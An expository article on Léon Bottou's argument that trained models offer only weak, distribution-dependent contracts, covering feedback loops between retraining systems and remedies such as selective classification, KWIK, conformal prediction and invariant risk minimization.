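# Machine learning with contracts: Léon Bottou's case for stronger guarantees on learned software

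## Why a trained model offers only a weak contract

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a model that tells cats from dogs in photographs, a programmer collects labeled photographs and runs a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model then becomes one part of a larger program, such as a mail filter, a search engine or a car's driving software.

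In July 2015, the French computer scientist Léon Bottou argued that learned parts disrupt the methods engineers have long used to build large things out of parts. He was giving an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille, and had joined Facebook's AI research laboratory that year.

### Contracts between parts

Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, began by noting that a car has about 30,000 parts, counting every screw, and an airplane has about 3 million. Nobody can think about 3 million parts at once. An engineer who needs a screw looks up its size, strength and weight, and leaves the alloy and the thread to whoever makes screws. Bottou calls this abstraction, which means thinking about a part's specifications instead of its details.

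With physical things abstraction works imperfectly. The cooling assembly of an engine may store and release heat in complicated ways, and then somebody has to look inside after all. These "leaks", Bottou argued, limit the complexity of what people can build. Mathematics has none, since whoever uses a theorem can ignore its proof. Computer programs come close to mathematics, and Bottou credited that closeness for their size: some 40 million lines of code in Microsoft Office, 400 million in the operating system Debian. (Lines and screws are different units, as the slides concede, but lines of code are rarely copies of each other.)

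A contract does for a piece of software what the data sheet does for a screw. It states what a component requires of its input, the precondition, and what it then guarantees about its output, the postcondition. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, worked the idea out in detail. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he compared it to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 meters, and pays 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation to deliver a package that weighs 9 kilograms.

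The contract also determines who is at fault. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the program that made the call, and if the postcondition fails after a correct call, the bug is in the component. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a caller who meets the stated requirements gets the stated result, and the supplier cannot add conditions later. Venners (2003) quotes Meyer as saying that the quality of individual components is not enough in a large system, and that an explicit contract at every junction matters more.

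With a sorting routine, for example, the caller supplies a list and a rule for comparing two items. The precondition is that the rule must not contradict itself, so if A comes no later than B, and B no later than C, then A must come no later than C. The postcondition is that the routine returns the same items in order. A programmer can rely on this without knowing which sorting algorithm the routine uses, and the library's maintainers can replace the algorithm.

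Java's maintainers did just that. The change was safe for programs with consistent comparison rules. OpenJDK's *JDK 8058109* explains that the old version silently ignored inconsistent rules, while the new one may stop with an error. *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) gives the error message: "Comparison method violates its general contract!" The routine catches only the violations it can detect with minimal extra computation.

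### When nobody can write the specification

A contract of this kind needs a specification precise enough to decide whether a given output is correct. Bottou took an example from *Perceptrons*, a book of the late 1960s by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in which the task is to decide whether a drawn shape is connected, meaning all in one piece. A perceptron is an early learning machine that adds up evidence from many detectors, and Minsky and Papert proved that it cannot do this task if each detector sees only a few points of the picture. A short conventional program can do it by starting at one filled square, marking the filled squares next to it, then marking their filled neighbors, and so on until it can go no further. The shape is connected if no filled square is left unmarked. Because "connected" has a mathematical definition, a programmer can prove that this procedure always gives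 the right answer.

People can tell a mouse shape from a cheese shape at a glance, though they may have to trace a tangled line with a finger to find out whether it is connected. But nobody has a mathematical definition of "mousiness", so programmers can't prove that an algorithm recognizes it correctly. They have to use rules of thumb or learning from examples. Bottou explained the rise of machine learning by arguing that as the amount of data grows, the rules get harder to write and learning works better.

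Engineers at Google had come to the same view by considering how machine learning systems are maintained. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) observe that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behavior in software logic without relying on outside data. The trouble with contracts therefore comes from the kind of problem machine learning is used to solve, not from sloppy engineering. If somebody could write the specification down, there would be much less reason to train a model.

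### "Less than 1% errors"

Developers use data in place of the missing specification, both to train the model and to judge it. The learning algorithm fits the model to one set of examples, the training set, and the developers then count the model's mistakes on a separate test set that played no part in the fitting. The error rate on the test set is a fair estimate of how the model will do in use only if the data distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs together with its correct answer, stays the same. A difference between the distribution in use and the one behind the training and test sets is called a distribution shift.

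Bottou made up a product called DeepVisotron, which "detects 1000 object categories with less than 1% errors", and asked what sort of contract that is. The slogan does not mean that the model rolls dice over each picture. It describes one particular test set, and if the distribution of images changes, the guarantee is gone. This is what Bottou calls a weak contract. (Large programs also contain learning algorithms that keep retraining while in use, and Bottou found a separate fault with those.)

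Some invented numbers show how far the guarantee can fall. Suppose a recognizer errs on 0.5% of images taken by day and on 50.5% of images taken at night. If a share *q* of the images comes from the night, the overall error rate is

(1 − *q*) × 0.5% + *q* × 50.5% = 0.5% + *q* × 50%.

For 20,000 images this gives:

| Night images | Errors by day | Errors at night | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
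| 200 (1%) | 99 | 101 | 1% |
| 2,000 (10%) | 90 | 1,010 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 (50%) | 50 | 5,050 | 25.5% |

The model is the same in every row. A developer whose test set looked like the first row could honestly advertise a 1% error rate, while a customer whose security camera runs around the clock would get something like the error rate in the last row. The average hides a warning sign in the developer's test results, where 1% of the images produced more than half of the errors.

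Publishing separate error rates for day and night would help a customer who knows how many night images to expect. But night images also vary (rain, headlights, an infrared camera), each kind has its own error rate, and no list of kinds is ever complete.

Bottou illustrated this with two smart programmers. One uses a sorting routine inventively, for example by sorting the letters inside each word of a dictionary so that anagrams end up with the same spelling. This works even if the routine's author never thought of anagrams. The other uses a trained object recognizer just as inventively and feeds it images unlike those in its test set. The recognizer outputs nonsense, and the program fails. Bottou adds on the slide that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help.

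Bottou describes the routine as sorting the data "however strange", which slightly overstates the guarantee, since the Java case shows that sorting also has a precondition. That precondition concerns the caller's own comparison rule. It is in the documentation, and the programmer can check the rule against it before running anything. The recognizer's precondition, by contrast, concerns how often things turn up in a whole stream of images, so a caller with a single photograph has no way to check it. It is also missing from the slogan on the box, which makes it a hidden clause in Meyer's sense. When the recognizer fails at night, Meyer's rule for assigning fault gives no answer, because the caller violated no stated condition and the supplier's figure was true.

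### Concepts and statistics

Statistical machine learning aims to build a classifier that works well under a certain distribution. In Bottou's view, artificial intelligence needs a stronger contract, under which the classifier recognizes a concept. A concept does not depend on how often its instances appear, so a car in an unusual place still counts as a car.

Recognizing the concept is the stronger contract. If a model errs on at most 1% of every kind of image, its overall error is at most 1% however the kinds are mixed. But a low overall error doesn't guarantee a low error on every kind, as the night images show.

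Bottou and a colleague built a detector to find people making phone calls, and it did well on the test data. They then found that it reported a call whenever a picture showed a phone close to a person, as Bottou recalls in NEC's *From the Frontline of the Research on Machine Learning in the US* (2019). The detector had learned the statistics of the images instead of how to recognize a phone call. In most internet photographs that show a person near a phone, the person is using it, probably because that makes a better picture. The test images had the same bias as the training images, so the test could not expose the mistake.

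The slides leave open a difficulty with this stronger contract. Nobody can spell out the postcondition "recognizes phone calls", for the same reason that nobody can define mousiness. Developers can only test the model on more pictures, and any finite collection of pictures again has some distribution. Making the collection odder and more varied gives better grounds for trust, but not the kind of guarantee that comes with a sorting routine.

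That difficulty leads into the talk's second challenge, which is about science more than engineering. Machine learning had progressed for decades through a single kind of experiment, fitting a training set and reporting performance on a test set, whereas physicists and biologists have to work much harder to design and interpret their experiments. Bottou thought this convenient situation was ending. Researchers used to select their data by hand to match the conditions of use, but nobody checks for that match when data is collected automatically, and the slides conclude that all large-scale datasets are biased. *ICML 2015 (Lille, France)*, an attendee's notes from July 2015, records one proposal from the talk, that papers should specify the limitations of their approach. Bottou wanted reviewers to demand this.

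### The idea enters AI safety

A year later, the argument appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper about accidents. The last of its five research problems is distribution shift, where the distribution a model meets in use, *p*\*, differs from the one it trained on, *p*₀. Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform well often under *p*\*, and they want some sign when it performs badly.

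They found the second missing. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and often still assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions, as some of them had seen. A safety check that depends on a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can also fail without warning.

The phrase "machine learning with contracts" comes from this paper. It refers to trying to build learning systems that "satisfy a well-defined contract on their behavior", by analogy with software design. Amodei and colleagues cite three sources for it, including Bottou's talk. They list the talk under the title ICML gave it, "Two high stakes challenges in machine learning"; on Bottou's slides and website, the title has "big" instead of "high stakes".

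"Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt", a 2014 workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google, is about technical debt, the later maintenance cost of building something quickly. A fuller 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues describes how even a repair can shift a model's inputs. A model takes an input from another system, that input is slightly off, and the model adapts to the error in training. Then somebody corrects the other system without telling anyone, and the model's predictions get worse.

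The third source is "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", a talk that the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang gave in December 2015. In later slides, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (2017), Liang, Steinhardt and Khani ask whether low expected error on test data is the right goal. If a model errs on 1% of cases, agents that maximize some goal, or adversaries who want the model to fail, could drive the inputs toward that 1%. A burglar who learns that the camera's software fails in the dark will come at night. The burglar causes this distribution shift deliberately, so the owner can learn very little about the next break-in from the old error rate.

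Amodei and colleagues say the simplest and most important way in which learning systems fall short of a contract is that most come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which they necessarily perform well only if the distributions in training and in use are identical. They say this condition is hard to check and rarely holds. It is hard to check because developers have plenty of labeled examples during training and few or none afterwards. Developers can still compare the inputs and would notice if, for example, pictures got darker, but they can't tell from unlabeled inputs whether the correct answer to the same input has changed.

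Amodei and colleagues share Bottou's aim, although they ask for systems that work under "weaker contracts that are easier to reason about", while his slides put a short list of remedies under the heading "ML with stronger contracts". "Weaker" refers here to the precondition, and the less a component requires of its surroundings, the more useful its guarantee is to the caller. Amodei and colleagues name three routes to such contracts in a few sentences but don't develop them.

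Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, drew the harsher lesson from Bottou's talk that machine learning lacks the capacity to produce guarantees comparable to those behind an airplane. Bottou presented the lack of sound engineering principles as a challenge for the field, and guessed that working around the difficulties "could save billions".

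## When learning systems change each other's training data

A trained model that is never retrained is at least a fixed function, so it always gives the same photograph the same label. But many web services keep retraining their models on recent user activity, so the part built into the program is the learning algorithm itself. Bottou treated this as a second difficulty, because the algorithm's output depends on its training data, and those data depend on every other module that helped decide what users saw.

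The weak contract of a trained model holds only while the data distribution stays the same. A system that chooses what users see and then learns from their reactions changes that distribution.

### How a small error keeps itself alive

Websites that show lists of search results, recommendations or ads usually order them by predicted clicks. Bottou took a common model for this:

P(click) = F(position) × G(context, item)

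F is the "click curve", or how much attention each position on the page gets. G is the item's "clickability" in a given context, such as a search query. Separating the two makes placement easy, because the program can sort the items by G and put the best one in the best position. The formula is slightly wrong, since it assumes that position matters equally in every context. Engineers expect such a small error to reduce performance only a little, and Bottou asked how bad the effect could be.

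His example has two contexts, C1 and C2, and two positions. The true position effects are 0.8 for the first position and 0.2 for the second in C1, and 0.6 and 0.4 in C2. Each context has two relevant items, with clickabilities of 0.12 and 0.10. The model uses one curve for both contexts, so its estimates fall between the true values. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.3, and that after each round the system re-estimates clickability from that round's clicks alone, dividing the observed click rate by the fitted position effect.

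| Context | Item | Position | Observed click rate | Estimated clickability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | worse (0.10) | first | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.080 | 0.080 / 0.7 = 0.114 |
| C1 | better (0.12) | second | 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.3 = 0.080 |
| C2 | better (0.12) | first | 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 | 0.072 / 0.7 = 0.103 |
| C2 | worse (0.10) | second | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 | 0.040 / 0.3 = 0.133 |

In C1 the worse item looks better than the other because it is in first place, so it stays there. In C2 the system demotes the better item. A round later the estimates are 0.160 for the better item and 0.086 for the worse one, so the order flips back, and it keeps flipping every round.

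The flipping in C2 reduces clicks by less than 2%. In C1 the wrong order permanently reduces them by about 10%, and the loss can be larger. Any item with a clickability above 0.07 can stay in first place ahead of the item with 0.12. Near that limit the page loses about 27% of its clicks, so a slightly wrong model can cause a large loss.

The usual test would not reveal the problem either. In C1 the model predicts click rates of 0.7 × 0.114 = 0.080 and 0.3 × 0.080 = 0.024, which are exactly the rates that occur, so a test set drawn from the same logs would show no error. There is also no distribution shift, so the weak contract holds even though the page is in the wrong order.

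In C1 the order never varies, so more data of the same kind doesn't help, but random ordering does. If each item appears in each position half the time, and the system uses only those pages for its estimates, it gets 0.12 and 0.10 in both contexts despite the wrong curve. The system has to keep the random pages separate, though. If it randomizes 10% of its pages and pools them with the rest, the worse item in C1 still gets the higher estimate, 0.113 against 0.086, and the order doesn't change.

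### The red team and the blue team

In Bottou's other example, a red team owns the code that selects a website's recommendations, and a blue team owns the code that chooses fonts and colors for the whole page. The red team can estimate click rates only for recommendations that users have seen often enough, so its code shows a small share of random ones, which engineers call exploration. Exploration loses some clicks, but without it the system can't find the most relevant recommendations. The blue team wants to emphasize things users will like, so its code runs a click model too. The code easily detects that some of the red team's recommendations are not very good and shows them in a smaller font.

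Suppose that in normal type, 6% of readers would click on a new recommendation and 5% on the current favorite, but small type halves the click rate. If the new item appears in small type, the red team measures 3% and drops it, although it is the better item. Exploration seems to find few good items, so the team explores less. When the team tries new inputs to its click model, performance falls in randomized tests, presumably because the changed model promotes items that still appear in small type. The team is pleased, because its original model appears to have been right.

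Bottou argued that having a manager or software architect pay more attention is not a solution, because micromanagement does not scale. With two teams there is one pair to watch, but with fifty there are 1,225. For each pair, somebody has to know what both models train on and how each one's output reaches the other's data, which are details that abstraction was supposed to let people ignore.

Researchers at the advertising company Criteo describe a similar problem in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025). One team predicts clicks, another predicts sales after a click, and the system shows the ad with the highest product of the two predictions. Each team picks its own input features, but the other team's features also influenced who saw which ad in the logs. Each model therefore attributes some of that influence to the ad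 itself, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Merkov and colleagues also simulated a team that adds a feature to its click model, decides that the feature isn't worth the engineering effort, and goes back to its old training procedure. The old procedure now picks worse recommendations than it did before, because the latest log comes from a system that used the extra feature. A day later the log no longer reflects that feature and the click rate recovers. If the team instead runs both versions side by side and trains them on a common log, the simpler version stays worse for as long as the comparison lasts. The training code is the same throughout, so no one could tell whether it works by reading it.

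### Naming the loops and analyzing them

In 2014, Sculley and other engineers at Google had already listed entanglement and hidden feedback loops among the maintenance risks specific to machine learning. A feedback loop arises when a system's output affects its own later input. Their 2015 paper summarized entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change how the model uses all the others.

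Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. Bottou's click model is a direct loop. Hidden loops can connect systems whose owners have no contact, such as two investment companies with separate stock-market models. The 2015 paper also describes teams that train a small model to correct another model's output, then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

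Bottou's slides refer to his earlier work at Microsoft for a way to analyze such loops. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places ads on the search engine Bing. They first showed that its logs can be misleading. Users clicked on the second ad more often when the top ad had a high predicted click rate (7.5% against 6.2%), which suggests that a good top ad helps the one below it. But when they split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the relation reversed in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The likely explanation is that people looking for something to buy click more on every ad.

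Bottou and colleagues' remedy is to write the system as a chain of equations that runs from the user's query to the revenue. The designers know most of these equations because they wrote the software, but they don't know the ones that describe the user. The researchers then randomized some settings of the live system. They could estimate from 12 million result pages how it would have performed with other settings.

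These estimates assume that what happens on one page doesn't affect the next, which is true only up to a point. Advertisers, for example, change their bids when the system changes. To allow for this, Bottou and colleagues assume that a setting θ moves so slowly that advertisers have always finished adjusting. A small change in θ then changes a result Y, such as revenue, by

dY = (∂Y/∂θ + Σₐ Ξₐ ∂Y/∂bₐ) dθ

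The first term is the direct effect. Ξₐ is how much advertiser *a* changes its bid *b*ₐ per unit of θ, so the sum adds the indirect effect through the bids. The formula works for small changes and for advertisers who bid rationally and whose ads appear often enough to measure. It also requires someone with a view of the whole system. The red team could not use it to write a guarantee for its own module that holds whatever the blue team does.

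### Loops in deployed systems

It is hard to find out how much harm these loops do in real products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of recommender systems, lists the obstacles: companies keep their data private, observation periods are short, and results are hard to reproduce.

The best field evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a new algorithm and the rest the old one. Both algorithms usually train on the same logs. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed a test on a recommender system with millions of users, in which some countries got a new algorithm that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher where users' interests overlapped more with those of users in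 the countries that got the new one. The old algorithm's training data now included clicks from users of the new one. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

A leak of this kind can reverse the result of a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares simplified algorithms by how many clicks they lose relative to always showing the best item. An algorithm that never explores may settle on a bad item, so when it runs alone, its expected loss grows in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that does explore, its expected loss stays below a fixed bound because the other algorithm does the exploring. The algorithm that never explores wins the test, the company deploys it to everyone, and exploration stops. Li and colleagues suggest watching for a drop in overall performance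 as the apparent winner gets more of the traffic.

Newer measurements are less clear. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at Dable, a South Korean advertising company, with a reference model whose training data contained no records from a rival model. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 with the reference model and 9.73 with a version trained on logs shared with the rival. Sharing can't explain the whole gap, because another version that also used none of the rival's records cost 10.74. The comparison covered only one advertiser for three days, and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

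Some feedback loops may be harmless. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) discusses possible feedback in a model that decides when to trigger shopping content. The triggering rate fell slowly from month to month, but engagement did not change significantly. The field evidence supports Bottou's claim that learning systems alter each other's data, but it doesn't show that the damage is usually large.

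### When a correction makes things worse

Trained models can interfere with each other even if nobody retrains them. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits best.

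For a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption described the bear as being on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. It described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although there was no person in the picture. The language model rates a bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person wearing them.

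To find out how common this is, Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's objects raised this to 69.1%, while correcting only its activities (words such as "holding") lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, and correcting all three components gave 86.9%. Better components helped on the whole, but nobody could rely on a particular improvement to help. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the reranker mattered more.

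In *Software Engineering vs Machine Learning Concepts*, Mineiro recommends training all the components together so that each adapts to the others' errors. He adds that this is often not feasible, and that large systems have to be divided anyway because many people work on them.

### Ordinary software has weak specifications too

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, use the captioning system to argue that these problems are "not fundamentally new". They start with a contrast that favors Bottou. A tax program might have separate components for income, deductions and printing the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies with the income component. In the captioning system, by contrast, all three components contributed to the mistaken caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector reported a blender with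 low confidence, the language model put it in a sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence.

Unlike the tax program, most software has specifications that are informal, incomplete or unwritten, and components that work alone can clash when combined. Telephone engineers met this problem when call forwarding and call waiting both tried to handle a call to a busy line. Kästner and colleagues also describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley, which destroys the end of the tag. Sometimes the clash happens outside the software, as when a heater warms a room while another device opens the window.

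For models that stay fixed, this objection removes much of Bottou's contrast between learned and ordinary software. Programmers build on components with vague specifications every day, and it mostly works. But Kästner and colleagues point out that for ordinary software, somebody can in principle supply the missing specification and use it to decide which component has to change. The plugins' developers can resolve their clash by agreeing that the weather tag comes first. Everybody can agree that the teddy bear's caption is wrong, but there is no rule for deciding whether the language model should have accepted a bear in glasses or the reranker should have rejected the person.

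Bottou's contrast is stronger for systems that retrain. Two plugins stay in the order the developers set, but the blue team's model may be different next week. A test of the combined system covers only the models used in that test.

Even so, some of the remedies carry over. Kästner and colleagues recommend isolating components and setting default rules for unforeseen conflicts. In a self-driving car, for example, components may output different speeds, and the car can always use the lowest. A similar rule for the website could require the red team to label its random recommendations and forbid other modules from treating labeled items differently. Such a rule applies to fifty teams as easily as to two, so it partly answers Bottou's point about scale. The site would lose some clicks because poor recommendations would appear in full-size type, and the rule would not cover influences that bypass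 the page's code, such as users who have learned to ignore recommendations altogether.

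## Guarantees that hold up better when the data change

Rules between teams cannot prevent changes in the outside world. To make learned systems more resistant to distribution shift, Bottou proposed in 2015 to judge them by how many different inputs they can answer correctly instead of by their average accuracy. He named selective classification, KWIK and conformal prediction as lines of research to build on, but did not discuss them in detail. All three let a system signal that it is unsure instead of always giving one answer.

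### Counting the inputs a system can answer

Bottou's argument depends on how unevenly inputs occur. On a search engine, a few queries are extremely common and most are rare. He makes the argument more fully in slides from his time at Microsoft. According to the slides, roughly half of all queries are unique. He modeled query frequencies with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common query occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

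Suppose there are 1 million possible queries, and a system answers a query correctly once its training data contain about 10 examples of it.

| Training examples | Queries it can answer | Share of traffic answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 69,000 | 81% |
| 20 million | 139,000 | 86% |
| 40 million | 278,000 | 91% |

Each doubling of the data adds about 5 points of average accuracy, so the second 5 points require twice as many new examples as the first. But each doubling also doubles the number of queries the system can answer. The Microsoft slides illustrate the diminishing returns with test errors of 8.1%, 8.01% and 8.001%, and suggest that at some point one should choose another problem.

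Bottou argued that rare queries matter even to a company that only cares about average accuracy, because the distribution of queries can shift. Training that minimizes the average error concentrates mistakes on rare inputs, and those inputs may not stay rare. If a news event makes the 100,000th query the most popular one of the day, the system in the first row fails on it, while the one in the second row doesn't.

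This works only for some changes in the data. The data distribution has two parts: P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which answers are correct for a given input. Bottou wanted systems that tolerate changes in P(X), but he had to assume that the training data describe P(Y|X) well enough. An election, for example, may change the correct answer to "who is the president", and training on more queries with their old answers would not help.

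Counting is also easier for search queries than for photographs. Two people can type the same query, but no two photographs are identical, so somebody has to decide which ones to treat as the same kind of input.

### Selective classification

A selective classifier is a model with a rule for when to abstain, usually a minimum confidence. Its answered share is the fraction of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If it answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 wrong, the answered share is 80% and the selective risk is 8/800 = 1%. A person or another program has to handle the remaining 200. Both numbers are necessary because a model that answers almost nothing can easily have a low risk.

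The 1% selective risk still depends on the data distribution. Suppose the 1,000 inputs were 800 day images and 200 night images, and the model answered 760 of the day images and 40 of the night images, with 4 errors in each group. If the proportions are reversed, then at the same rates the model answers 190 of 200 day images with 1 error and 160 of 800 night images with 16 errors. The selective risk rises to 17/350, or 4.9%, and the share of images answered falls to 35%.

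The owner can see that fall without knowing any of the correct answers, so it serves as a warning. An ordinary error rate doesn't provide one. But the warning only appears if the model is less confident at night. The speech recognizers that Amodei and colleagues described often stayed confident on noisy recordings, so a selective classifier built on one would keep answering.

### KWIK: abstain or be right

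KWIK ("knows what it knows"), which Bottou credited to Lihong Li and Michael Littman, gives a much stronger guarantee. Every answer the learner gives must be accurate, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The learner may abstain, after which it is told the correct answer, but the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit. When the data are noisy, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

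In the noise-free case with a finite list of candidate rules, the learner keeps every rule that agrees with the examples it has seen so far. If all the remaining rules give the same answer to a new input, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the correct answer then rules out at least one candidate. With 1,000 candidates, the learner can abstain at most 999 times.

The learner may have to abstain 999 times. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 switches rings a bell, so there is one candidate rule per switch, and an adversary asks about the working switch last. The learner abstains on all the others. A program that always guessed "silent" would be wrong only once in 1,000 questions, but KWIK doesn't allow any mistakes.

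This is close to the kind of contract a sorting routine has, since it doesn't depend on how often inputs occur. But it holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. If two switches ring the bell, the learner discards every other rule as soon as it finds the first switch, and then answers "silent" for the second without warning. Nobody can list candidate rules for recognizing mice or phone calls and be sure that the true one is among them.

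### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the true rule. It uses a trained model to produce a set of answers, such as "cat or fox", that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the conformal coverage. The set is larger when the answer is more uncertain, and a set containing every possible answer is equivalent to abstaining.

The split version, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe it for pretrained models, uses labeled calibration examples that played no part in training. A common score for an example is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly. For *n* calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, the threshold *q* is the score at position

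⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are in increasing order. (The brackets mean rounding up.) With 99 examples and a target of 90%, that is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at most *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, so with probability of at least 90% it is no higher than the threshold. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets.

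However, the guarantee is an average. If 80% of images are taken during the day, and the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 97.5% of day images but only 60% of night images, overall coverage is 90%. When half of the images are taken at night, coverage falls to about 79%. Conformal prediction replaces an error rate measured on one test set with a theorem, but the theorem has the same weakness as the slogan on Bottou's box, because it requires new data that resemble the old.

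### How conformal guarantees fail in use

The guarantee can fail even if the data don't change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Between calibration and use, they changed only numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities favor the most likely answer.

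Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 69% and 31%. If the threshold from calibration admits answers with a probability of at least 35%, the second answer is in the set at temperature 1 but not at 0.5, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

With three precisions and four temperatures there were 12 settings. In one experiment the models always ran at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, while the calibration used each setting in turn. The target was 0.90, and these are averages over the eight models:

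| Benchmark | Calibrated on the same setting | On another setting (mean) | On another setting (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth benchmark, coverage fell by only a few points on average. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicted how much coverage would be lost. Calibrating on every setting and using the largest of the 12 thresholds restored the coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. A contract's precondition therefore has to mention the software's settings as well as its data.

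When the data do change, the loss of coverage is just as hard to predict. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the measured size of the shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. How much a model relied on its most important input predicted the loss better, but this held mainly for one family of models, and on one task the model relied heavily on a single input yet lost almost no coverage.

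Lin and colleagues adapt conformal prediction for language models that face prompts from a new domain, using a method first released in October 2025. The method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from prompts in the new domain. If a kind of prompt is three times as common in the new domain as in the calibration data, calibration examples of that kind count three times as much when the method sets its threshold. The researchers tested 16 models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 school and professional subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. Standard conformal prediction often fell short of its 90% coverage target. The reweighted version had higher median coverage for every model, but its prediction sets were somewhat larger.

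The repair requires a batch of prompts from the new domain, though not their correct answers. It also assumes that the model does about equally well on prompts with similar meanings. The formal guarantee is 90% minus a term for how much the scores differ between domains, and nobody can measure that term without correct answers from the new domain. The method wouldn't help in Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiment, where the prompts were of the same kind before and after the change. Every example would get about the same weight, so the threshold would hardly move.

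### Invariant risk minimization

None of these methods changes what the model has learned, but Bottou's later research tried to do that. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with the example of a model that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pastures, so it learns to label green landscapes as cows and misclassifies a cow on a beach.

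Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards useful information. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. They therefore keep the data in separate "environments", such as different places or times, and look for patterns that are the same in all of them. They aim for a low error in the worst environment, including ones the model has never seen. This is close to the stronger contract from Bottou's talk, which is to recognize a concept wherever it appears.

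Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. If *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is

minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment at once.

This is hard to compute, so the practical version fixes *w* at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

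minimize Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

If scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty grows. The number λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

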